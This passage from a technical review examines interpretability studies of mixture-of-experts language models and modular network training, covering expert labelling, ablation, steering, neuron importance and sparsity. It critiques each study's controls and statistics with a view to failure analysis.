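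An expert's typical inputs also don't always indicate its function. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores the two separately, comparing the tokens an expert receives with the tokens it makes the model more likely to output. An expert that closes brackets in mathematical typesetting may receive tokens from any subject and look unspecialized in a routing log, even though its function can be described in one line. Conversely, an expert that receives mostly medical text might only help with punctuation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by similar content or by the similar processing they need.

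An expert could work normally while the router fails to select it for a token that needs it, or selects it for a token that the expert handles badly. In the car industry's list of failure modes, these would be "no function" and "unintended function". But an analyst can only call a selection wrong after establishing which expert the token needed, and the routing log records only which expert the router selected.

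Routing statistics may be more useful for the detection column. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in ordinary text, the routers' highest softmax probability at each token fell on average, meaning that they favored their top expert less strongly. A monitor could use such drops to flag unusual input, even if no one knew what any single expert does.

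## Interventions on experts and on the neurons inside them

To find out what an expert does once the router has selected it, researchers have to examine the expert's output or interfere with it.

### Labelling experts by their output

Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform fine-grained tasks. Their best example is an expert in OLMoE that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Closing brackets would make a good function entry because its failures are easy to describe, such as a bracket left open or closed too early.

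They labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, nearly 1,100 experts in total. For each expert, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of varied text, in sequences of 32 tokens.
2. At each token, multiply the expert's routing weight by the length of its output, which measures how far the expert moves the running total.
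3. Keep the 40 sequences with the highest peaks.
4. Show 20 of them to a language model, along with the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely, and ask for a label of 3 to 12 words.
5. Have a language model use the label to tell ten of the remaining sequences from ten on which other experts in the same layer were active.

Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. However, half of the test sequences are positive, so a scorer that marked every sequence as positive would already get 0.67. A score of 0.8 could mean that the scorer correctly marked eight of the ten positives and wrongly marked two of the ten negatives as positive.

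Herbst and colleagues report that "very few" experts were hard to label, and they examine five, with scores from 0.18 to 0.46. The labels were usually too narrow. For example, the label for one expert in OLMoE described verbs of achievement and overcoming, because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in the examples. The expert actually promoted all sorts of action verbs, including "pull" and "call", and the scorer accepted only one of the ten positive sequences.

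A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Another OLMoE expert scored 0.88 with a label about names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones. Closer study showed that the expert responds to letter sequences common in such names, and it also responded to the website name GuruFocus. An analyst who copied the label into the function column would record GuruFocus as an unintended activation, even though the expert was responding to letter sequences as usual.

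### What experts receive and what they promote

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without written labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. The resulting score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They calculated it once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens its output promotes.

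| OLMoE expert | Label, shortened | Label F1 | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing game mechanics | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Non-Western names and places | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

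The bracket closer receives almost the same mix of tokens as its neighbours but promotes a much narrower set.

In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that these experts specialize in fine-grained tasks more than in broad domains. But some of the increase is automatic, because merging narrow clusters into broad ones tends to hide differences between distributions. The broad clusters also may not correspond to subjects. The paper's one example at that level is a cluster of word stems, so a low score with 10 clusters is weak evidence that no expert specializes in a subject such as biology.

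### Checking the labels by attribution

Herbst and colleagues used *direct logit attribution* to test whether the labelled experts influence the output as their labels suggest. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final running total with a list of numbers for that token. Each expert adds its output to the running total, so researchers can estimate how much that output directly raised a particular token's score.

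They randomly chose ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers. They used each expert's label to generate 20 test cases, each with a trigger word, where the expert should activate, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the "the" before "room", and the target is "room". They then ranked the experts in the layer by their contribution to the target.

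In most cases, the labelled expert was either the largest contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. A place in the top eight therefore shows only that the router selected the expert and that its output helped, while being the largest contributor shows more than that.

The control prompts were test cases written for other experts in the same layer. The router did not select the expert in 80% of them. With eight of 64 experts running, a randomly chosen expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The 80% figure is therefore roughly what unrelated prompts should produce, and it is not a sign of unusual selectivity.

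Attribution also does not show what would happen without the expert, because another expert might make the same contribution. It leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, a serious omission for an expert in layer 4 of 16. Herbst and colleagues describe the test as causal, but they recommend that anyone using the labels check them with ablations.

### Concepts in single neurons

The neurons inside experts seem to be less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, which is one reason to expect clean labels. Herbst and colleagues tested six MoE models and six ordinary ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code, and simple properties such as containing a digit. For each concept, they selected the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone.

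In MoE models, a classifier using one neuron was often nearly perfect. Ordinary models did much worse with one neuron and improved as $k$, the number of neurons used, grew. The advantage of MoE models was larger in those that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

The comparison probably favours MoE models. It uses the best result from anywhere in each model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, whereas the ordinary model OLMo-7B has 32 layers. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent it. They balanced the examples before this filtering and do not describe rebalancing them afterwards. If 90% of an expert's remaining examples were punctuation, a classifier that always answered "punctuation" would have an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron.

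### Switching off the standing committee

Masking an expert tests its importance more directly. Wang, Xu and colleagues masked DeepSeek-V2-Lite's standing committees, the few experts in each layer that receive much of the routing weight in almost every domain. They suppressed one layer's committee, rescaled the remaining routing weights, and tested the model on MMLU.

| Masked layer | Committee size | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, as share of answers given |
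|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 55% | 36% | 14% |
| 26 | 2 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 5% |

The damage is striking, particularly in layer 10, where the committee is a single expert. But the last column, which is calculated from the others, suggests that masking impaired more than the model's knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and the masked models did worse than that even on the questions they answered. Perhaps masking disrupted the answer format, and the scoring counted some malformed outputs as wrong. The researchers identified the committees from routing at the last token of the prompt, which would fit this explanation.

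The test also lacks a control. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they did not systematically compare the committees with random experts or with non-committee experts that run equally often. The second comparison matters more, since masking an expert that rarely runs would have little effect whatever its role. Without it, we can't tell whether the committee is a special core or whether masking any experts that run as often in this model would be just as harmful.

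Results from OLMoE make the size of the damage more surprising. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one to seven of the eight active experts, starting with those with the highest routing weights, and measured the change in the model's loss. In the tested layers between 0 and 9, removing seven experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, equivalent to a drop of about 8% in the probability of the correct token. The last layer, layer 15, was more sensitive. Removing two experts there added 0.155 nats, and removing seven added 0.431, a drop in probability of about 35%.

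The two results are hard to compare because they involve different models and because a small rise in loss can matter more for a quiz answer than for ordinary text. Still, the OLMoE experiment suggests that early and middle layers have a lot of redundancy, and *From Observation to Intervention* points out that removing nearly any choice of experts from them will look harmless. However, the average rise of 0.083 nats could hide a few large failures. The study used 500 token positions for each setting, and a rise of about 4 nats at ten of them, with no change at the rest, would give the same average. If those ten were the rare inputs that matter for safety, an entry in the effects column based on the average would be badly wrong.

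An experiment on individual facts had better controls. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others to find the experts that a particular answer depends on. Deactivating those experts made the model fail on the question significantly more often than deactivating random ones. Deactivating experts picked for a different question was only 2–3% more disruptive than random deactivation, so the selected experts matter for their own question in particular. However, the success rate was far from 100%, and the method worked much less well when the model knew the answer in more than 80% of the languages. The paper speculates that such knowledge may be more robust to ablation.

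### Steering with very small experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak, in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, went beyond ablation by also forcing experts to run and rewriting their outputs. Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 8 layers of 1,024 *rank-1* experts. A rank-1 expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction:

$$\Delta h = w \, f(r \cdot h) \, v$$

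Here $h$ is the hidden state, $r$ is the direction the expert reads, $f$ is a fixed function, $v$ is the direction it writes, and $w$ is the routing weight. The router maps tokens and experts to points in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

Comparing $v$ with the model's vocabulary gives a list of the words an expert promotes. One expert's list begins with "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's with "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts, judged about 15% to be clear specialists and classed 65% as moderately polysemantic. A rank-1 expert has a single direction by construction, but not necessarily the single meaning they also attribute to it, because one direction can promote several unrelated kinds of word.

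They then intervened in several ways, each of which resembles a different failure:

- Suppressing one expert associated with time words lowered the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts. Suppressing a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. For number words and discourse words, suppression had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected the target expert on the test prompts.
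- Steering moved each token's position in the routing space towards a chosen expert, which imitates unintended function. On 44 prompts, including irrelevant ones such as "The recipe calls for", steering towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%. The increase for geographic words was 56%, and for social words such as "family" and "team" it was only 3%.
- Rewriting the output direction of a geographic expert imitates an expert that runs when it should but gives the wrong output. The probability of geographic words fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts.

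The suppression test included random experts as a control, and suppressing them had no measurable effect. This is a weak control because the model uses about 12 of the 1,024 experts per layer for each token, so a random one was almost certainly inactive. A fairer control would be another expert that the router had selected for the same prompt.

Steering a token towards one expert also changes its distance to every other expert in the layer, so the effect may come from a group of experts. When the researchers steered towards a time expert and a geographic expert in the same layer at once, the increase in time words fell from 567% to 41%. With the second expert in a different layer, it fell only to 513%. An analyst could not predict the combined effect of two such faults in one layer by adding their separate effects.

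Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge that it is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. OLMoE is more than 80 times larger, and each of its experts contains 1,024 neurons. A rank-1 expert is effectively a single neuron with its own routing weight, so the findings may apply more to neurons than to the experts in a typical model.

### Scoring neurons by their contribution

Zhou and colleagues studied the neurons inside full-sized experts. Their importance score, Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling, measures how much neuron $i$ of expert $e$ contributes to the layer's output over all the tokens $t$ in a set of texts:

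$$I_i^e = \sqrt{\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right]^2} \; \lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight, or zero if the router did not select it, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\lVert w_i^e \rVert$ is the length of its outgoing weight vector. Suppose two neurons have outgoing weight vectors of length 2. One has an activation of 3 on a single token, with a routing weight of 0.5, and scores $\sqrt{1.5^2} \times 2 = 3$. The other has an activation of 1 on 16 tokens, with a routing weight of 0.25, and scores $\sqrt{16 \times 0.25^2} \times 2 = 2$. A neuron can thus rank highly through a few large contributions or many small ones.

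They applied the score to six models and nine groups of texts: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free generation and as multiple choice, plus code. For each group, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. They then measured how much these sets overlapped between two separate samples of the same group, and between different groups. Random sets would share 6.25% of their neurons.

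| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Highest possible overlap across domains, given the count per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 49% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 40% |

Across the models, overlap was 58–74% within a domain and 15–24% across domains. Some of this difference must come from routing, because a neuron contributes nothing when its expert does not run. The last column estimates what the overlap across domains would be if routing alone determined the sets. In that case, each expert's neurons would keep the same ranking in every domain, and two domains would differ only in how many neurons they drew from each expert. The actual overlap is much lower, so different domains use different neurons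 even within the experts they share.

Vocabulary also explains only part of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in every group of texts. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but they made up 9–16% of all positions. In OLMoE, overlap across domains doubled to 48%, which suggests that common words account for much of the sharing. But the gap between the two kinds of overlap was still 74–91% of its original size, so the model relies on different neurons for the same words in different contexts.

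### Domains that cross expert boundaries

If a domain's neurons all belonged to a few experts that handled only that domain, those experts could serve as a component. To see how close the models come to this, Zhou and colleagues counted *exclusive* neurons, which are in the top set of only one domain. They calculated an expert's *enrichment* for a domain by dividing the domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons by the domain's share of the layer's exclusive neurons. For example, if 50% of an expert's exclusive neurons are medical, compared with 10% of the layer's, the expert's enrichment for medicine is 5.

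On average, 13–23% of the experts in a layer were significantly enriched for a given domain, and these experts held 66–83% of the domain's exclusive neurons. That share is well above what they would hold if the neurons were spread evenly, but the researchers chose the enriched experts and measured their share on the same texts, which would raise it somewhat.

Experts still match domains poorly. In Qwen3, 16% of the experts is about 20 per layer, so a row for "medicine" would have to cover roughly 1,000 experts across the 48 layers. Experts that are not enriched for a domain also contain 17–34% of its exclusive neurons. The enriched experts are also used for other domains. The percentages imply that an average expert is enriched for between 1.2 and 2.1 of the nine domains. In Qwen3, the experts enriched for a domain received 40% of the router's selections on text from that domain and 14% on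 text from the others.

Exclusive neurons are also a minority, making up 28–40% of a domain's top set. The rest are in the top set of at least one other domain. The study treats medical generation and medical multiple choice as separate domains, so a neuron important only for those two would not count as exclusive. Merging the generation and multiple choice formats might therefore make the subjects look more separate.

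These results could explain why studies of whole experts have produced conflicting results. An expert can receive extra medical text because it contains many medical neurons, and still look like a generalist because it contains other neurons for code and chat.

### Removing a domain's neurons

A neuron can have a high importance score without the model needing it, so Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10% of neurons for each domain and tested the model on matching tasks. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models. Qwen3, for example, had scored 87% and 88% on them before the removal. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on a benchmark of school-level word problems to about 1% or less. When they removed a random 10% of neurons instead, no score fell by more than 16 points.

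A single score can be misleading. Removing the medical multiple-choice neurons from Qwen1.5 raised its score on a medical benchmark from 15% to 46%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, whereas the model without those neurons mostly answered "yes" or "no".

The random control shows that it matters which neurons are removed, but the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. Because the top sets include neurons that several domains share, a model without its top code neurons might also fail at mathematics or be unable to write coherent sentences. These experiments therefore support listing a severe effect in the worksheet if the neurons fail, but they do not show that the effect is limited to one function.

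In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether groups of experts are selective in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They named six families of experts in advance, each tied to a language or capability, and measured the effect of removing them with four metrics and a second, independent set of texts. Only the Arabic family met their strict criterion for a selective module. A looser criterion would admit three of the six, but Spanish passed it by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009. An analyst could reasonably consider a row for Arabic in this model, but whether Spanish or code gets one would depend on an arbitrary threshold.

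### One task or many topics

The labels from Herbst and colleagues imply that most experts are coherent, but Lasy and colleagues, who developed RouterInterp, concluded that experts combine unrelated specialties. Both groups studied OLMoE and scored written descriptions with F1, so their results look contradictory.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the description | Sequences with the expert's largest outputs | Features that lead the router to select the expert |
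| Test | Recognize the expert's strongest sequences | Predict whether the expert runs on new text |
| F1 on OLMoE | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.60 on average |
| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The scores are compatible because the two tests measure different things and the first is easier. A score of 0.8 on the first test is 40% of the way from the score for always answering "yes" to a perfect score, while 0.60 on the second is 46% of the way. This comparison is rough because F1 is not a linear scale, but it removes most of the apparent gap.

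The neuron results are also compatible. A neuron that responds to one concept can belong to an expert that handles many concepts, since each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons. An expert could also still have a single task even though RouterInterp found that an expert's features fall into about 11 clusters of meaning, because a task such as continuing a phrase after "and" comes up in text on many subjects.

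The conflict is over how much of what an expert does is covered by a short label. OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts for each token, so an average expert processes one token in eight, which is far more than the share of ordinary text made up of LaTeX brackets or role-playing games. The labels come from the 40 strongest of roughly 62,500 sequences, and if an expert has a dozen unrelated functions, one of them could easily dominate its top 40.

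One of the five failed labels illustrates the disagreement. It described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the expert's 20 examples. The others included the beginnings of "Answers", "jungle" and "Nissen", drive letters in file paths, and a web address. Herbst and colleagues say the label failed because the labelling model overlooked these. But the expert could equally have several unrelated functions, as RouterInterp would predict, or one general function, completing a string from its first letter or two.

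For failure analysis, the choice between these readings determines whether the expert is assigned one function or several, and therefore which outputs count as failures. Measuring the share of an expert's total output that falls on tokens fitting its label would help decide between them. An analyst could reasonably assign a single function to an expert that closes brackets and barely changes the running total on other tokens.

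## Experiments that train networks to form separate modules

Developers build the experts in a mixture-of-experts model as separate modules. Training can also push an ordinary network towards forming separate modules, either by penalizing connections between groups of neurons or by removing most connections. Researchers have tried several methods that do not specify what any module should do, so any specialization has to come from the task.

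### Eigenvalue penalties and clusterable starting weights

Filan and colleagues, who measured clusters in ordinary networks, also tried to strengthen them. One of their methods uses the eigenvalues from spectral clustering. The lower the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, the more easily the network divides into $k$ groups. In the four-neuron network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the second eigenvalue is 0.2. It would be 0.1 with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and 0 if no weight connected the two pairs. The eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so training can lower them along with the error.

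They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They kept the network small because the eigenvalues took so long to compute, which they later found was largely due to a coding problem. Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | N-cut when shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle | Test accuracy |
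|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly and makes networks more clusterable in both the absolute and the relative sense. The relative gain appears only after pruning. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but the shuffled copies had even lower n-cuts, so the gain seems to come from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. After pruning, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, a sizeable increase for an easy task.

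Their other method changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average weight the same but raises the share of weight inside the tagged groups from about 10% to 46%.

In fully connected digit classifiers, this method worked better than the penalty. After pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary networks, and accuracy was only slightly lower (98.3% instead of 98.4%). About 48% of a typical cluster's weight still crossed its boundary. In convolutional networks the method mostly failed, and no VGG network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. However, Filan and colleagues used a milder setting there (0.8 instead of 0.6), so the architecture may not be the only reason for the failure.

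Random tags cannot give a group a function. The groups might develop separate functions during training, but Filan and colleagues measured only how the weights clustered.

### Charging for the length of connections

An ordinary network has no geography. If two neurons in a layer trade places and keep their connections, nothing about the network's output changes. In a brain, a long connection takes up space and energy, which may be one reason why brains are modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitated this with brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and charges for the length of each connection:

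$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $d$ is the distance between the neurons it joins, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller term penalizes the constants in the neurons' formulas. The distance is the sideways offset plus the spacing between layers. If the layers are 0.5 apart, a weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25 when one neuron is directly above the other, and 0.75 when they are offset sideways by one unit.

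Training reduces the weights gradually, but this can leave two neurons at opposite ends of their layers even when the network relies on the connection between them. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the most heavily connected neurons in each layer and swaps each with whichever neuron in that layer reduces the total cost most. A swap changes the neurons' positions without affecting the network's output.

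The results are easiest to interpret for networks that learned formulas. One network learned to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which share no inputs, and split into two parallel modules, one for each output. Another learned to compute the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$. In one of its layers, the only active neuron closely tracked the quantity under the square root. An analyst could state the function of each of these parts.

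Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as none or modest. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. Error on the formulas grew by between 28% and about tenfold, though from a very low level.

A network trained to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this arrangement to majority voting for error correction, but engineers use voting in safety systems so that two working channels can outvote a failed one. In this network, losing any module makes most answers wrong, so an analyst would have to treat the modules as three parts that must all work. The function column would also be awkward to fill in, since no two modules can add reliably without the third.

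### Navigation modules in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied connection costs to networks that steer an agent around a small grid in three tasks. In two tasks, one on a flat grid and one in three dimensions, the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. In the third, it must reach the correct one of two keys. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and receives each object's coordinates relative to the agent.

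Soligo and colleagues replaced the penalty $d\,|w|$ with $\log((d - d_s)|w| + 1)$, where $d_s$ adjusts how much a connection's length matters compared with the size of its weight. The logarithm favors a few large weights over many small ones. When $d - d_s$ is 1, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10. Under the original formula, the two totals would be equal. They also pruned the weakest weights, then trained the networks further without the penalty.

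Liu and colleagues had found modules by looking at diagrams. Soligo and colleagues automated this step:

1. Build one graph from the weights and another from the correlations between neurons' activity.
2. Leave out the inputs, which connect to almost everything, and divide each graph with the Louvain algorithm, which moves neurons between groups to raise modularity. Then add each input to the group it connects to most strongly.
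3. Score the weight-based division by adding its *isolation*, the average share of a module's weight that stays inside, to its agreement with the activity-based division.
4. Merge neighboring modules in whichever way raises the score most, and stop when no merger raises it.

The merging step increased isolation by 17% and agreement by 34% on average. These gains are weak evidence that the modules are better, because the algorithm chooses mergers to raise the sum of those two measures. Merging also tends to raise isolation because connections between two modules become internal once the modules are merged.

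Interventions provide better evidence. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, or perturbed it by reversing their signs, and observed the agent for 10,000 episodes. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in the three-dimensional task and vertical moves by 95% in a network for the key task. In a second network for the key task, trained with a weaker connection cost, the modules were less independent. Disabling one reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42%.

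Disabling a module and reversing its signs resemble different failure modes, which most lesion studies do not cover. In the first key network, vertical moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 when the vertical module was disabled, and when its signs were reversed there were 103 failures for every success. A worksheet could list "does not move the agent vertically" and "moves the agent the wrong way" as separate failure modes of the same part, with a measured effect for each.

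This comes about as close to a complete row as any of these experiments, but the setting makes that much easier. Each coordinate describes a position along one axis and each action moves the agent along one axis, so a module that connects the two has an obvious function. Both modules in the key networks use the input that identifies the correct key, so they are not fully independent, and a fault in that input would affect both. A network trained on the video game Pong formed only one module.

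By the point where modules emerged, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average, although the finished networks had about a tenth as many parameters as usual, or fewer.

### Rewarding clusterability directly

Golechha and colleagues turned their clusterability measure $C$, the fraction of squared weight that stays inside modules, into part of the training objective:

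$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $C_u$ is the clusterability of part $u$ of the network, and $\lambda$ sets how much separation counts. (The paper also prints the formula with a plus sign, which would discourage clusters if $C$ keeps its definition, and it gives $\lambda$ as 40 in one place and 20 in another.)

The researchers cut each layer into equal blocks of adjacent neurons, because when they tried starting from clusters found by an algorithm, the advantage disappeared during training. These blocks are easy to enter in the identification column, because anyone can find "the first quarter of the neurons in layer 2". Their boundaries are also set before the modules have learned anything.

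With four modules, this pressure raised the clusterability ($C$) of the language model Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 after two rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Because $C$ uses squared weights, it makes the separation look more complete than it is. If weights within and between modules have similarly shaped distributions, a $C$ of 0.97 still leaves about a quarter of the absolute weight between modules, because three times as many connections run between modules as within them.

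A small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 did better, solving the task completely while every part of it became fully clusterable. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled that of ordinary networks, so it probably learned the same algorithm. Golechha and colleagues did not assign its modules separate roles.

### One cluster on and one cluster off

One experiment looked for roles among four modules in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The "on" test switched off every module but one, to find which classes the remaining module was sufficient for. The "off" test switched off only that module, to find which classes it was necessary for.

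One module was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, and another for deer. The module that mainly recognized ships also helped with airplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this is because all three have a pointed front end. The shared feature could also be a blue background, which Csordás and colleagues proposed to explain why their classifier mistook airplanes for birds and ships. The two explanations would give the module different functions. A module that detects pointed shapes should still work when a ship is in front of a green hillside, whereas one that detects blue backgrounds should fail. The on and off tests cannot distinguish these functions because they group the images only by class.

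The network classified more than 95% of images correctly in every class. This is probably accuracy on the training images, since the much deeper VGG networks of Filan and colleagues reached only 86–91% on new ones. So the tests may partly reflect how the modules divided up images the network had memorized.

Golechha and colleagues also measured the *effective circuit size* for each class by removing connections until only those that contributed to recognizing it remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular network. Some of this difference would arise without any specialization, because three-quarters of the connections in a fully separated layer with four modules are zero and so cannot contribute to a circuit. A network with the same number of zeros placed at random would be a useful control.

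### What the modules do in GPT-2 small

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text while dividing its feed-forward layers into four modules. They report that the modular model can handle most samples with one or two modules, while an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text needs three or four for a large fraction of them.

The paper's appendix describes a different calculation. For each sample that the intact model predicted correctly, the researchers kept only one module on at a time and counted how many of the four failed alone. A count of one means that each of the other three could predict the sample correctly by itself. All four modules failed alone on about 30% of samples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the modular one.

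On that reading, the modules look more interchangeable than specialized, and the paper also describes them as similarly useful. Alternatively, the modules may not matter much for these samples, since the rest of GPT-2 kept working during the test. Neither explanation gives an analyst a function to list for each module. Switching off all four modules at once would help to decide between the explanations, because any sample the model still got right did not need the modules.

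### The withdrawn workshop version

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier account of this method, appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Golechha withdrew it from the preprint server arXiv on 26 July 2025, saying that some interpretations of the results were incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well" in further experiments. The withdrawal notice refers readers to the 2025 paper for corrected results.

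The notice does not identify the incorrect interpretations, and the 2025 abstract keeps the earlier claim that the modules learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The second version of the 2025 paper, dated 7 February 2025, predates the notice by more than five months. It calls the approach promising and leaves harder tasks and larger models to future work. The results for small networks may well hold, but the admission about scaling is a good reason not to extrapolate from them.

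### Removing nearly all the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. They did not define any groups. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is unlikely to take part in many unrelated computations.

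They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (*dense*) models with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged performance on its task.

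One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head then copies that value to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. With so few connections, an analyst can trace a failure to the next part, which was not possible with clusters that had thousands of outside connections.

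Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model failed in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. Someone who knew only the circuit's external function could easily miss this specific failure, as with the shorted capacitor in SAE's filter.

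The bracket circuit is harder to isolate, however. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217 more. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each one took a researcher about a day.

### Roles that hold across all text

A part that has a clear role in one task may do something else in other text. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all parts of the string circuit kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such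 as "after a word for speaking".

To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and keeping it only where the rule applies limits the rise to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. A good rule had to recover at least 75%, and keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. The rule could also cover no more than half of the text, to exclude rules that are nearly always true.

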